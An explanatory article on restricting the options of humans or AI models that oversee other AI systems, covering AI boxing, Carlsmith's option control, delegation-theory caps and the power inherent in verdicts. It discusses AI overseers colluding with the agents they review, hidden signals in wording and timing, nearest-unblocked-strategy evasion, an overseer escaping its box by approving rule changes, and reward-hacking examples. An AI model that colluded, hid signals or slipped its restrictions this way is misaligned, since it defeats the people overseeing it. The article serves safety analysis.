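# Boxing an overseer: restricting the options of the human or AI that supervises an AI system

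## What an overseer is and what it means to box one

Boxing an overseer is a strategy for making the supervision of artificial intelligence (AI) safer. An overseer is the human or AI whose judgements train, approve or stop another AI system. Because an overseer may use this power badly, boxing limits what it can receive, send, remember or physically affect, without trying to change what it wants. The name covers several related proposals with no single founding paper. Much of the thinking behind them began with a different problem, how to confine a dangerous AI.

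### An overseer at work

Suppose a company lets an AI agent look after its servers. The disk that holds customer records is almost full, so the agent makes three proposals: delete old log files, buy more storage, or take an administrator's password and reorganise the whole system. Before anything runs, an overseer, who may be an engineer or a second AI model, scores each proposal from 0 to 100. The company's software then carries out the proposal with the highest score, if that score is above 70. Here the server agent is the overseen agent, and the score is the overseer's verdict. Other arrangements use other verdicts, such as a choice between two proposals, an approval or a veto.

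Developers can also feed the scores back into training, so that the agent learns to propose whatever the overseer rates highly. A score then affects both what happens to the full disk and what the agent will tend to propose later, including on problems nobody has thought of yet. An overseer who only skims the proposals before scoring them is likely to end up with an agent that does superficial work.

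Because so much depends on the verdict, the overseer's motives and weaknesses matter. The engineer may be mistaken, for instance because she does not know that the law requires the company to keep those logs. The agent may manipulate her with a justification for the password that leaves out what the password is for. A competitor may bribe her. She may also have ambitions of her own, and a server agent that holds an administrator's password and responds to her scores would be useful to her. An AI model in her role has much the same weaknesses. It can misjudge, the agent's text can steer it, and it can collude with the agent by approving what it ought to flag. A clean record does little to rule out ambition in a person or a model, since an ambitious overseer has good reason to score sensibly for months to avoid being noticed and replaced.

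No single remedy covers all of these failures. Better motives would address bribery and ambition but not honest mistakes. Narrower options can block the channels through which manipulation or bribes reach an overseer, and can put what an ambitious overseer wants out of reach. But they don't prevent honest mistakes either, and may cause more of them if the overseer has less information.

How far an overseer can be trusted depends partly on who or what it is. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a distinction from Greenblatt and colleagues between trusted and untrusted labour. Labour is trusted if one can assume that whoever supplies it is not scheming to undermine the safety effort. His standard examples of trusted labour are human labour and very weak AI systems such as GPT-4, and his standard example of untrusted labour is another copy of the system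 being overseen. The assumption is reasonable for most human reviewers, but not for the bribed engineer. Boxing matters most when trust is in doubt, whether the overseer is a person or a model.

### Where the idea of a box comes from

Boxing began as a way to handle an AI whose goals its developers do not trust. They give the system no network connection and no machinery it can operate, and they limit its communication to a narrow channel, such as typed answers on a screen. The worry that the human who communicates with the AI is a weak point goes back to a role-play that the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky first ran in 2002. He played the confined AI and sometimes got the human gatekeeper to release him, though he calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

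In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the oracle AI, a system that does nothing except answer questions. They concluded that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges. An AI overseer can be quite similar to an oracle. A model that only returns scores is repeatedly answering the question of how good a proposed action is.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defines a boxed system as one that can affect the outside world "only through some restricted preapproved channel" (quoted in Kaindl and Ferdigg's *Superintelligence Safety*, 2019). The containment may be physical or informational. The channel cannot be closed completely. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, points out that an AI has to interact with the world to be of any use, and that small interactions are hard to eliminate.

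All of these proposals box the AI. The person who reads its answers, and who can do things in the world that it cannot, usually stays outside the box and keeps all their ordinary options. Boxing an overseer also restricts that person, or the AI that has taken over their job. One design even seals a human overseer in a room with the overseen agent.

### Changing options and changing motives

Bostrom divides the ways of controlling a powerful AI into capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. Boxing is a form of capability control, along with incentive methods (surroundings that give the system reasons to cooperate), stunting (limits on its mental faculties or information) and tripwires (tests that shut the system down if they detect dangerous activity). His motivation selection methods include giving the system explicit goals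 or rules, giving it modest ambitions, and specifying its values indirectly, through a process for working them out. A developer could also start with a system whose motives are already roughly human or benevolent and then raise its intelligence.

He arrives at this scheme through two principal-agent problems, in which one party depends on another to carry out its wishes. In the first, a sponsor depends on an employee, and in the second, a developer depends on an AI. An overseer can raise either problem. The engineer who scores the server agent is an employee on whom the company has to rely. If the company replaces her with a model, it exchanges the employee problem for the AI problem and still has to rely on the overseer's judgement.

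Carlsmith draws a similar line between option control and motivation control. On his account, an AI goes rogue when its best rogue option beats its best non-rogue option by the AI's own standards. A rogue option is a course of action in which the AI seeks power or influence that nobody gave it. Motivation control shapes the AI's standards, while option control leaves them fixed and changes the options by removing rogue ones, making them less likely to succeed, or improving what the AI gets if it cooperates. The same reasoning applies to a human overseer. If the engineer wants control of the server agent, the company can ensure that no score she gives ever releases a password. She still wants control but has lost one way to get it. Raising her salary would also be option control, but it would not be a box.

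Bostrom and Carlsmith use "capability control" differently. Bostrom uses it for all ways of limiting what a system can do, whereas Carlsmith uses it only for control over an AI's abilities and calls limits on its surroundings "environmental control". An overseer's box is mostly environmental control, since the overseer stays as clever as before. A box will usually also limit the overseer's information, which Bostrom treats as a kind of stunting. "Option control" is the better label for the whole strategy because it covers all of these limits and makes clear that motives stay as they are.

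In ordinary life people combine the two kinds of control without much thought. A shop relies on its cashiers not wanting to steal, and it also locks the safe.

### The four kinds of limit

A box around an overseer can restrict its inputs, its outputs, its memory and time, and its contact with others. These measures come from several proposals, none of which contains this exact grouping.

With a limit on inputs, the engineer sees the command the server agent wants to run and the files it would touch, but not the agent's written argument for running it. This prevents the argument from misleading her, but also withholds any useful information in it, so choosing what to withhold takes some care.

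A limit on outputs restricts what the overseer can send or do, including physical actions. For example, the engineer may be allowed to enter only a score. *LLM Wardens* (2026) describes an AI overseer with this kind of limit. The warden is a model that follows the conversation between a user and an AI agent. Most designs for monitoring one AI with another let the monitor filter the agent's actions, but the warden cannot block the agent's outputs. It can only advise the user on whether the agent may be attempting persuasion and how to respond. The usual reason for an output limit is to guard against the overseer, but this one is meant to preserve the user's autonomy. A warden with bad motives would still have some influence, because users may follow its advice.

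Limits on memory and time both restrict how long a plan the overseer can carry out. A model might begin every review with no record of earlier ones, or the engineer might have ten minutes per proposal. An overseer that cannot remember yesterday's proposals will find it hard to pursue a scheme that spans fifty of them. However, the memory limit depends on the other restrictions. If the model can attach comments to its scores and sees those comments with the next proposal, it still has a memory, and wiping its internal state achieves little.

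Limits on contact determine whom the overseer can communicate with and how. For example, the server agent and its overseer might exchange only proposals and scores. Carlsmith's measures against collusion include restricting the channels between AI overseers and the AIs they oversee, and paraphrasing the material under review so that hidden signals in the wording are less likely to survive. He also suggests finding and blocking Schelling points, which are choices that two parties can converge on without communicating. Limits on contact can't prevent that kind of coordination, and two copies of the same model may reason similarly enough to achieve it.

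### Boxing, monitoring and training

Boxing the overseen agent is the older strategy. A company that cuts its server agent off from the internet has boxed the agent but left the engineer who oversees it unrestricted. The company can box both, but the drawbacks differ. The agent must act on the servers to be useful, so each restriction on it risks blocking work that the company wants. The overseer only has to read and judge, so restricting what she can send may do little harm, while restricting what she can read may make her judgments much less accurate. However tight her box is, she must still be able to send out her verdict for oversight to happen.

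Monitoring the overseer means checking her verdicts. A second reviewer might rescore one proposal in twenty, or slip in a deliberately bad proposal to see whether she flags it, a test that Carlsmith includes for untrusted AI overseers. He compares oversight to the guards in a prison and static protections to the bars, so monitoring an overseer adds another guard and boxing her adds bars. Monitoring is subject to what Carlsmith calls oversight scarcity and oversight latency. There may be too little checking to cover enough actions, and a check may come too late to stop the harm. A box can work without anyone detecting misconduct, but its designers have to anticipate the ways out, which Carlsmith considers substantially harder than recognising misconduct as it happens. So there is a case for monitoring even a well-boxed overseer, at least while nobody can be confident that the box has no gaps.

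Training an overseer to have better motives is motivation control, which differs from boxing most clearly in the case of memory. *SIGMA* (2026), a set of written safety principles for AI models, says that a model should not store information in a way that would let it act on earlier context outside the view of its principals, the people it answers to. A memory limit erases the information whether or not the model accepts this principle. *SIGMA* also says that a model should not frame information for its principals so as to push an oversight decision in a particular direction. The corresponding limit restricts the overseer's inputs, so that some of the slanted framing never reaches it.

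An overseer may not learn the principles its training was meant to instil, or may abandon them when the stakes rise. It may also find ways around the limits placed on it, and a more capable overseer will presumably find more. Carlsmith therefore thinks option control is most promising for AI systems that fall short of superintelligence, and expects that full-blown superintelligences will probably also need a mature science of motivation control.

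## What restricting options achieves when motives stay the same

If an overseer's motives stay the same, a box changes the overseer's behaviour only by removing options. People sometimes feel differently about a job once their employer restricts them, but fixed motives are the simplest case to start from. When the company restricts the engineer who scores its server agent's proposals, the benefit depends on what she would have chosen without the restriction and what she chooses instead.

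### Choosing from a shorter list

Suppose the engineer can approve any one of five plans for the full disk and always picks her favourite. The values below are invented. A higher number means that the engineer, or the company, likes the result more.

| Plan | Value to the engineer | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Give the server agent the administrator's password | 9 | −20 |
| Let the server agent create a new administrator account | 8 | −20 |
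| Buy storage from a friend's firm at a high price | 4 | −1 |
| Delete the old logs | 3 | −5 |
| Buy storage at the market price | 2 | 5 |

Without restrictions, she approves the password plan. If the company forbids deleting the logs, nothing changes, because she wasn't going to delete them. When someone chooses like this, removing an option changes her behaviour only if it was her favourite.

Forbidding the password plan does change her behaviour, but she moves to the new administrator account and the company is no better off. If the company forbids that as well, she buys storage from her friend, and the company's result improves from −20 to −1. If it then forbids favouritism too, she deletes logs that the law requires the company to keep, and the result falls to −5, even though favouritism was itself bad for the company. A restriction that changes her behaviour therefore helps only if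 her next choice is better for the company than the plan she gave up.

A restriction that has no effect today can still be useful as insurance. The engineer has no particular interest in deleting the logs, but a competitor who wants them gone could pay her to do it, and that plan would then become her first choice without any change in what she cares about. In practice, the company knows roughly what each plan is worth to itself and can see what she approves, but it has to guess what each plan is worth to her (the middle column of the table). It therefore doesn't know what she will do when it takes her favourite away.

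### The nearest unblocked strategy

Yudkowsky calls the move from the password to the new account the "nearest unblocked strategy". The entry *Nearest unblocked strategy* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates it with a story about programmers who give an AI the goal of making people happy. At first the AI organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. After an upgrade it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and add a heavy penalty for administering heroin, so the AI turns to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the official schedule, and it considers inventing a new one. They penalise forcing drugs on people by any means, and it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily.

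When the programmers penalise that as well, the AI goes back to the garbage and all seems well. It then becomes capable enough that nobody can edit it against its will, and it notices that it could alter people's brains to produce extreme levels of natural opiates.

Every patch in the story rules out the AI's favourite plan, and each time the next favourite serves the same goal in much the same way. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out that the banned behaviour probably had a high value by the AI's own standard, so behaviour that closely resembles it is likely to have a high value too. The programmers add penalties to the AI's goals, whereas a box would leave the goals alone, but in both cases the AI takes the best remaining option. According to Arbital, people also do this when a government outlaws a profitable practice, very often switching to a similar one that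 barely stays within the letter of the law.

According to Arbital, the problem is to be expected when an agent searches for whatever achieves its goal, when the possibilities are too numerous and complicated for anyone to be sure of having described all the relevant ones, and when the designers can't specify exactly what they value. It would not arise in noughts and crosses, where someone who forbids a player to use the centre square can check the other eight squares and confirm that none of them is equivalent to the centre.

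The best argument for a very narrow output channel is that the company can think through everything the engineer might output. If she can enter only a whole number from 0 to 100, she has 101 possible verdicts on a proposal, whereas written comments would allow too many to consider. However, the effect of a score depends on the proposal it is attached to. A score of 85 is harmless on a plan to buy storage but not on a plan to create an administrator account, so the company also has to limit which plans a high score can set in motion. The engineer could also carry out a scheme through a series of scores over several weeks. Fifty reviews allow more than 10^100 different sequences of scores, too many for anyone to check one by one.

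Arbital concludes that it is better to list what an AI may do than what it may not, because a blacklist has to grow with every new idea the AI has and a whitelist does not. In the server example, the company would specify the few kinds of plan that a score can trigger and automatically reject everything else. This would also reject some good plans that nobody thought to list.

In a comment on the entry, the AI-safety researcher Paul Christiano largely agreed with the analysis but doubted that people would actually face the problem. He thought a system that maximises something except for a list of bad methods was so clearly doomed that reasonable people would build something else. He favoured designs that do not maximise an explicitly defined goal at all. Yudkowsky replied that he would bet on "approval agents", systems meant to do what an overseer would approve of, running into the same trouble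 once somebody spelled out the design. Christiano's argument is less reassuring for overseers than for the systems he had in mind, because an ambitious engineer already has a goal that nobody designed, and her employer can only rule out some ways of pursuing it.

### Making a rogue option not worth taking

In the table, every plan succeeds once the engineer approves it. Real attempts to gain power can fail, so a box can also work by leaving a rogue option available but making it not worth the risk.

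Carlsmith compares an AI's best rogue option with its best non-rogue one, and four features of the AI's motives affect the comparison. Ambition is how much the AI wants the power it would get if it succeeded. Inhibition is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get that power. Failure aversion is how much it dislikes what happens if the attempt fails, and satisfaction is how content it is with its best non-rogue option. The comparison also works for people, and in an earlier essay in the same series, Carlsmith applies it to an employee deciding whether to steal from her company by hacking into the payment system. She has to weigh the money against the hacking itself, the chance of getting caught, and the job she already has.

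Carlsmith doesn't turn this into a formula, but a simple one is easy to write down. Let p be the chance that the attempt succeeds, as the person making it sees it. She goes rogue if

p × ambition − (1 − p) × failure aversion − inhibition > satisfaction.

Suppose the engineer assigns a value of 100 to controlling the server agent, 20 to doing her job honestly, −10 to deceiving her colleagues and −50 to being dismissed after a failed attempt. If she thinks an attempt has a 60% chance of success, going rogue has an expected value of 60 − 20 − 10 = 30, which is more than 20, so she tries it. At 50% the expected value is only 15, so she keeps to her job. The tipping point is 80/150, or about 53%. Requiring a second signature on every password request could lower her chance of success enough to stop her from trying, even though she might still get the signature by trickery.

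The tipping point depends on her motives. If she doesn't mind being dismissed, because she is leaving next month anyway, it drops to 30%. If control is worth 1,000 to her, it drops to under 8%, and a box that would stop most people would do little to stop her. If the company makes honest work more attractive, raising her satisfaction from 20 to 35, the tipping point rises to about 63%, and she would no longer take the original 60% gamble.

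The calculation covers only one path, and the engineer will use the best one she has. If there are two ways to get the password and the company makes one harder, she takes the other. Carlsmith makes this point about an AI that could take over the world easily and in many ways. Its inhibitions would matter much less, because it could probably find a method that didn't conflict with them. The same reasoning suggests that closing paths does more than lower the odds. If the only way left to get the password is to frame a colleague, and the engineer would never do that, her scruples will stop her. A box can therefore make weak good motives more effective without strengthening them.

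*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, which sets out an earlier version of this analysis, argues that classic accounts of AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that an AI could easily take over by many routes. Without that assumption, an AI's choices become much more complicated. An overseer that can only return scores is far from being able to take over easily, so it would normally face these more complicated choices. Carlsmith also thinks the debate has focused too much on two extremes: AIs that would behave well whatever their options, and restrictions that would hold whatever an AI wanted. If a company has some reason to think its overseer's motives are only mildly bad, the box doesn't need to withstand the worst motives imaginable.

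Deterrence requires the overseer to have a realistic idea of her chances, because p in the formula is her estimate, which may differ from the company's. If she underrates the box, she may try something and fail, which is unpleasant but informative. If she has found a gap that the designers missed, they will believe they have deterred her when they haven't. A very capable AI might find gaps that no human could have anticipated, which is the main reason Carlsmith doubts that we can rely on option control for superintelligence.

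### How much discretion to leave

So far the engineer has chosen among separate plans, most of which the company would be glad to forbid. Often, though, her options lie on a scale, and the company needs her to choose a point on it because she knows something the company doesn't. Economists call this the delegation problem. According to *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023), Bengt Holmström introduced it in 1977. A principal has to let a better-informed agent decide, but the agent's preferences are biased, and any discretion that lets the agent use the information also lets the agent act on the bias. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) analyses a version in which the principal can't pay for good decisions and can only commit to a set of permitted decisions, from which the agent picks a favourite. A box on an overseer's outputs is such a set.

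Suppose the overseer decides how much access the server agent gets, from 0 (none) to 1 (everything). After studying the case, she knows the right level, t. The company doesn't know t and considers every level from 0 to 1 equally likely. It wants access set at t, but she wants t + b, where b is her bias, perhaps because an agent with more access is more useful to her. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the level chosen and the level it wants, so large mistakes count for much more than small ones.

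With no restrictions she always chooses t + b, which can be above 1, and the company loses b² every time. If the company sets a cap c, she still chooses t + b when the cap allows it and otherwise chooses c. The cap constrains her whenever t is above c − b, and the best cap equals the average right level in those cases. That average is halfway between c − b and 1, which equals c when c = 1 − b.

The company's expected loss under this cap has two parts. In a share 1 − 2b of cases she stays below the cap, and the loss is b² as before. In the remaining share, 2b, the decision is always 1 − b. The errors there are spread evenly from b too high to b too low, and their average square is b²/3. Adding the two parts gives

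(1 − 2b) × b² + 2b × b²/3 = b² − (4/3)b³.

| Bias b | Loss without a cap | Best cap | Loss with the best cap | Share of cases at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.9 | 0.0087 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.7 | 0.054 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 100% |

A company that ignored the overseer and always set access at 0.5 would lose 1/12, or about 0.083. At a bias of 0.1, the overseer's loss is far lower than that even without a cap, and the cap reduces it only slightly. At 0.3, she is worth consulting only with the cap, since her loss is a little above 0.083 without it and well below with it. At 0.5, she would choose the cap whatever she had learned, so the company would gain nothing by asking her. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, confirm that for any larger bias the best rule is a fixed decision of 1/2.

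The cap removes the highest access levels, which on a company's servers are presumably the most dangerous ones. Below the cap, an overseer with a bias of 0.3 still grants 0.3 too much access. When she chooses the cap itself, the company learns only that the right level was somewhere in the upper range, and that range has to be larger when the bias is larger. The cap also doesn't reduce the largest possible error, because when full access would have been right, the decision is now too low by b instead of too high by b.

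Melumad and Shibano found that the simple cap is the best rule without randomness, and Goltsman and colleagues later showed that, in the model, it remains the best rule when randomness is allowed. The company could try to reduce the bias below the cap too by announcing that it will partly randomise the result if the overseer asks for more access, which she dislikes because her losses are also squared. But to shift her decisions down slightly in the low cases, the company has to add enough randomness to all the higher cases to stop her from exaggerating, and it loses more from the randomness than it gains from the shift.

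Whether a cap is the best design depends on the kind of bias. Alonso and Matouschek find that an unbroken range of permitted decisions is best when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned. Melumad and Shibano find that when the bias varies strongly with the facts of the case, the best design can be to permit only two decisions, which resembles an approval or a veto more than a score.

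All of this assumes that the company knows b, but in practice it would have to estimate it. The same model shows how much a wrong estimate matters. If the true bias is 0.3 and the company, thinking it is 0.1, sets the cap at 0.9, the loss is 0.063. This is worse than the best possible 0.054 but still much better than no cap. If the true bias is 0.1 and a suspicious company sets the cap at 0.7, the loss is 0.015, which is 50% more than with no cap. At this level of bias, any cap below 0.8 is worse than no cap. Too tight a cap can therefore do more harm than the bias it was meant to control, at least when the overseer's knowledge is valuable and her bias is small.

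The company could also offer overseers a choice of terms and infer from their choices how biased they are. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* finds that if the principal's dislike of errors rises steeply enough with their size, it is better to set one cap for everyone.

In the standard model the overseer already knows t, but a real overseer has to read the proposal, which takes effort. Ball and Gao study an agent who starts out uninformed and decides how much effort to put into learning. An agent with little control over the decision has little reason to investigate, so a tight box can make an overseer careless even if it has no effect on what she wants. Their best design for a slightly biased agent has a cap and also a gap in the middle of the scale, around the decision the agent would make if she had learned nothing. In the server example, the company would forbid the safe middling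 score that an engineer gives to a proposal she hasn't read. Without that option, she gains more from reading it. Ball and Gao also find that, under some conditions, the principal does better with a slightly biased agent than with an unbiased one, because the principal gives up less by penalising ignorance in this way when the agent is biased. Their result depends on how burdensome the effort is, and it isn't much of a reason to seek out biased overseers, but it shows that a well-chosen restriction can sometimes lead an overseer to learn more before she gives a verdict.

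### What good conduct inside a box shows

If the engineer works in her box for a year and does nothing wrong, the company still can't tell from that record whether to give her more freedom. Suppose the company removes every plan on the list at the start of this section except the storage plan at the market price. An honest engineer and an ambitious one would both approve it, because the box has removed every option on which they would have differed. The problem remains even with overseers who aren't trying to deceive anyone, since the ambitious engineer doesn't have to hide anything or even think about her reputation to make the same choice as the honest one.

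The better the box works, the less the company learns about the overseer's motives from a clean record. Suppose the company starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that she is ambitious enough to abuse her position. Suppose also that an honest overseer would certainly have a clean year, while an ambitious one would misbehave with 80% probability if unrestricted and 5% if boxed. A clean year without the box would lower the 10% to about 2%, but a clean year with it would lower the 10% only to about 9.5%. Removing the box would produce better evidence, but it would also expose the company to the behaviour it was worried about.

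A boxed overseer's behaviour still gives some evidence of its bias. In the delegation model with a cap of 0.7, overseers with biases of 0.1 and 0.3 make identical decisions in 40% of cases and different decisions in the rest. In those remaining cases, a company that later finds out what the right access level was can measure the bias. This is a reason to leave overseers some discretion even where a fixed rule would do about as well. However, the measurement may not hold when the stakes are higher. In the model, the bias is the same everywhere, but an engineer who is slightly too generous with read-only access might behave quite differently if she could take control of the whole system.

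The AI in Arbital's story is helpful at the beginning, when it can't yet conceive of anything worse, and again just before the final disaster, when the programmers have blocked every bad plan it has thought of. Its good behaviour in either period is weak evidence of what it will do with new options. An overseer can acquire new options without anyone deciding to loosen the box. A model may get an upgrade, the company may connect the overseer's scores to another system, or the overseer may notice an option it had missed.

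Testers can try to get around this by offering an overseer a fake rogue option that looks real. The test works only if the overseer can't tell that the option is fake, and Carlsmith expects advanced AIs to be good at spotting fakes.

Testing the box is separate from testing the overseer, and in some ways easier. Carlsmith recommends stress-testing, in which a red team (a group playing the attacker) tries to defeat the restrictions. If an escape would take five steps, the team can attempt each step separately, under conditions where succeeding at it doesn't lead to a real escape. A successful attack shows that the box has a hole, though not necessarily how to close it. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because the red team may have been less capable than the overseer it stood in for, and even an equally capable team might have missed a way out that the overseer would find.

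## Why an overseer's verdict is itself a form of power

An overseer in a perfectly secure box still gives verdicts. The engineer who can only score the server agent's proposals can't copy a password or write to a competitor, but her scores still decide what happens to the company's servers. A boxed AI that answers questions usually has no such authority, which is the main reason to doubt that methods for boxing an AI will work for boxing its overseer.

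### How far the comparison with AI boxing holds

A box makes an AI safe by limiting its influence to a narrow channel. But an overseer's job is to influence another system through verdicts, so the box has to leave open the channel that matters. If this argument is right, boxing cannot make an overseer safe without ending the oversight.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that an AI in a perfect box still affects the world through its answers, and might use them to trick or persuade people into giving it more control. According to Arbital's *Boxed AI*, the central difficulty of boxing is finding a channel that the AI can't use to manipulate its operators but that still carries information important enough to change larger events.

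In *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, Yudkowsky sketches a conversation about this difficulty. Alice wants to seal an AI in a chamber on the Moon with a single radio link. When Bob objects, she limits its answers to a few bits and suggests asking which of two policies is better. Bob replies that even this answer could steer the future towards a hostile AI. Alice then proposes a system whose proofs of pre-chosen theorems go to a checker, which outputs a 0 or a 1 before thermite destroys it. Bob agrees that this might work but thinks it would be useless, because knowing that a theorem has a proof wouldn't save the world. A boxed overseer has much the same problem as a boxed AI that gives useful advice, because the most useful output of each is also the most dangerous.

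The remaining difference between an oracle and an overseer is who acts on the output. People can debate an oracle's answer for a month and then ignore it. An overseer's verdict normally takes effect at once, because the company appointed the overseer so that nobody else would have to judge every proposal.

How useful the verdict is to an overseer depends on what she wants. If a competitor is paying the engineer for customer records, a box that lets out only scores removes almost everything she could sell. If she wants control of the server agent, the scores are what she needs, but the box still limits her. She has to wait for the agent to propose something she can use, whereas without the box she could write instructions to the agent or hand over the password herself.

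Contrary to the last step of the argument, the company has options between leaving the channel open and ending the oversight. It can let the engineer stop plans but not start them, have her choose from a short list, or use her scores to pick a plan but not to train the agent. These arrangements give a hostile overseer very different amounts of power.

### A veto, a choice and a rating

Suppose each good proposal from an agent is worth 100 to the company, blocking a proposal is worth 0, and a catastrophe costs 10,000. The numbers are invented. Suppose also that 1% of the agent's proposals are catastrophic. With no overseer, the company runs everything and can expect

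0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 10,000 = −1

per proposal, so it would do slightly better to switch the agent off.

An honest and competent overseer with a veto blocks the catastrophes and passes the rest, which raises the expected value to 99. A hostile overseer can block every good proposal and pass only the catastrophes, which lowers it to −100. She destroys all of the agent's benefit, but she can't raise the probability of a catastrophe above the 1% that the company faced without her. She would also be easy to notice, because she would block 99% of proposals. A more careful saboteur might approve everything and seem merely lenient, and the expected value would then be −1.

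This limit on the veto depends on the agent not trying again. If the agent submits a new proposal after each refusal, a hostile overseer can keep refusing until the agent proposes a catastrophic action, which takes 100 attempts on average, and then approve it. The company would have to cap the number of attempts. The limit also assumes that blocking is harmless, but a hostile veto over urgent security patches could cause a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened.

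Now let the overseer choose one of ten independent proposals. An honest chooser almost always finds a good one, so the expected value is about 100. A hostile chooser needs only one catastrophe among the ten, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. The rest of the time she has to pick a good proposal. The expected value is

0.096 × (−10,000) + 0.904 × 100 ≈ −866.

An overseer who picks from ten proposals can make a catastrophe at most ten times as likely as it would be with a single proposal. A similar limit holds for quantilizers, which are systems that rank the actions people have demonstrated by some imperfect measure and pick at random from the top fraction q. Building on work by Jessica Taylor, Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that a quantilizer takes any given action at most 1/q times as often as the demonstrators did.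 Both limits offer protection only if the source of the options rarely produces catastrophes. A tenfold increase may be tolerable if one proposal in a million is catastrophic, but if one in twenty is, a hostile overseer will find a catastrophe among her ten options 40% of the time. If the agent colludes with her and puts a catastrophe on every list, she will find one every time.

If the agent maximises the overseer's rating, her options are no longer limited. The agent searches for whatever she will rate highest, so she can in effect choose anything it can think of. Suppose she rates catastrophes highly and each of the agent's ideas has a 1% chance of being catastrophic. If the agent considers 100 independent ideas before each proposal, it finds a catastrophe 63% of the time, and with 1,000 ideas it almost always does. Training on her ratings may make even this search unnecessary, because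 the agent learns to produce what she wants and the 1% figure no longer applies to its proposals.

| Kind of verdict | Value with an honest overseer | Value with a hostile overseer | Chance of catastrophe with a hostile overseer | Chance of hostility above which the company should switch the agent off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | 99 | −100 | 1% | about 50% |
| Choice among ten | 100 | −866 | 9.6% | about 10% |
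| Rating that the agent maximises | 100 | close to −10,000 | close to 100% | about 1% |

The last column assumes that the overseer is either entirely honest or entirely hostile. A company could benefit from giving a veto to someone it thinks is only slightly more than 50% likely to be honest, but it would need to be about 99% sure of someone's honesty before letting an agent maximise that person's ratings.

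Maximising a rating also magnifies honest mistakes. In one of Carey's experiments, a learning system drove a simulated car between two hills. It was supposed to reach the finish line quickly, but it was rewarded for being further to the right, so it stayed on the right-hand hill and never finished. Another system, rewarded for making a hopping robot lean forward, made the robot lean forward and fall over. Similarly, an overseer who slightly overrates some kind of bad plan would occasionally pick one from a list of ten, but an agent that maximises her ratings would search for such plans.

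The engineer who scores the server agent's proposals has all of these powers. She chooses a proposal by giving it the highest score, she can veto proposals because of the threshold of 70, and the agent is trained to maximise her scores. The developers could remove that last power by training the agent on something else, but they would lose whatever the agent could have learned from an honest engineer.

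### How small verdicts add up

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question, so a choice among four options carries two bits. Fifty such choices carry 100 bits, enough to pick out one of 4⁵⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible sequences. The engineer might choose among four permission settings for one account on Monday and among four backup schedules on Tuesday. No single setting would alarm anybody, but after fifty choices the server agent might be able to read every disk and switch off the logging.

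The 100 bits measure how finely she can steer, but not how much damage she can do. If all the paths lead to much the same outcome, her choices make little difference. They matter most when each choice affects which options she gets later, because she can then reach outcomes that were not on any single list.

A hostile overseer who makes repeated decisions also has more chances to cause a single large harm. In the worked example, if she picks from fifty lists of ten, she has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one catastrophe. The chance falls to 39.5% if she can only veto or pass fifty single proposals, which is the same as with no overseer.

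*What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, proposes a way to combine many small answers into something useful. It imagines a malicious genie in a bottle who can communicate only through a filter, which checks whether the genie has found a mathematical proof of a certain form and reports only yes or no. The owner conjures up a new genie for each question and destroys any that fails to produce a proof. By asking about the proof's length and then adding random constraints, the owner could extract a proof a trillion symbols long in about 80 questions, supposedly without the genies influencing which proof it was.

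Commenters objected that the genies might coordinate without communicating, each withholding ordinary proofs so that the only proof to get through contained something that would free a genie. The post's author replied that a genie who cares most about its own survival would not make that sacrifice, but later added a note that the scheme doesn't work at all. Copies of one model that take turns as overseer might also coordinate without communicating, especially if they share a bias, such as one in favour of other AI systems.

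The genie's filter also accepts messages only in the first ten minutes and always reports after exactly ten, because the timing of an answer can carry information. If the server agent can see how long the engineer took over each score, she can also send information through her timing, which the rule about whole numbers doesn't restrict.

### When the overseer's judgement replaces a goal

An overseer's ratings have the most influence when the agent has nothing else to go by. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, Christiano describes an agent, Arthur, and its human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur has no separate goal such as winning at chess, so it makes a chess move because it expects Hugh to rate that move highly.

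Arthur, the AI, acts only when an action looks good to both it and Hugh, its overseer, so the less capable of the two limits the quality of Arthur's decisions. The arrangement can still be useful because Arthur can predict Hugh's verdict on most actions instead of asking him. The predicted Hugh can have hours for every decision, powerful computers and many assistants, and can judge each small step in a chess program's search as well as the final move. Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping* describes developers who ask the real Hugh about only some actions and use his answers to train a model of his judgements. If they ask about one action in a thousand, each answer stands in for about a thousand decisions, so a hostile Hugh would influence far more decisions than he judges.

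Christiano thinks the design fails gracefully. If Hugh, the overseer, is careless, then Arthur, the AI he supervises, works half-heartedly, and people soon notice. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the problem. But Christiano makes an exception for cases where Hugh deliberately approves of actions that conceal the mistake, and an ambitious overseer would do that.

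Hugh's ratings can also change the oversight arrangement itself, because Arthur can alter its own reasoning or accept a different overseer if it expects Hugh to approve. Christiano counts this as an advantage, since it lets people correct early design mistakes, but it could also let a boxed overseer escape her restrictions. If the server agent can propose changes to the review rules, the engineer could give a high score to a proposal that removes her box. The company would have to keep such proposals away from her and let somebody else decide them.

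Narrowing the rating can also encourage dangerous risks, as one of Christiano's examples shows. Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. Christiano suggests that Hugh should give a high rating only if Arthur knows the bridge is safe, and that the ratings should reflect how bad each outcome would be.

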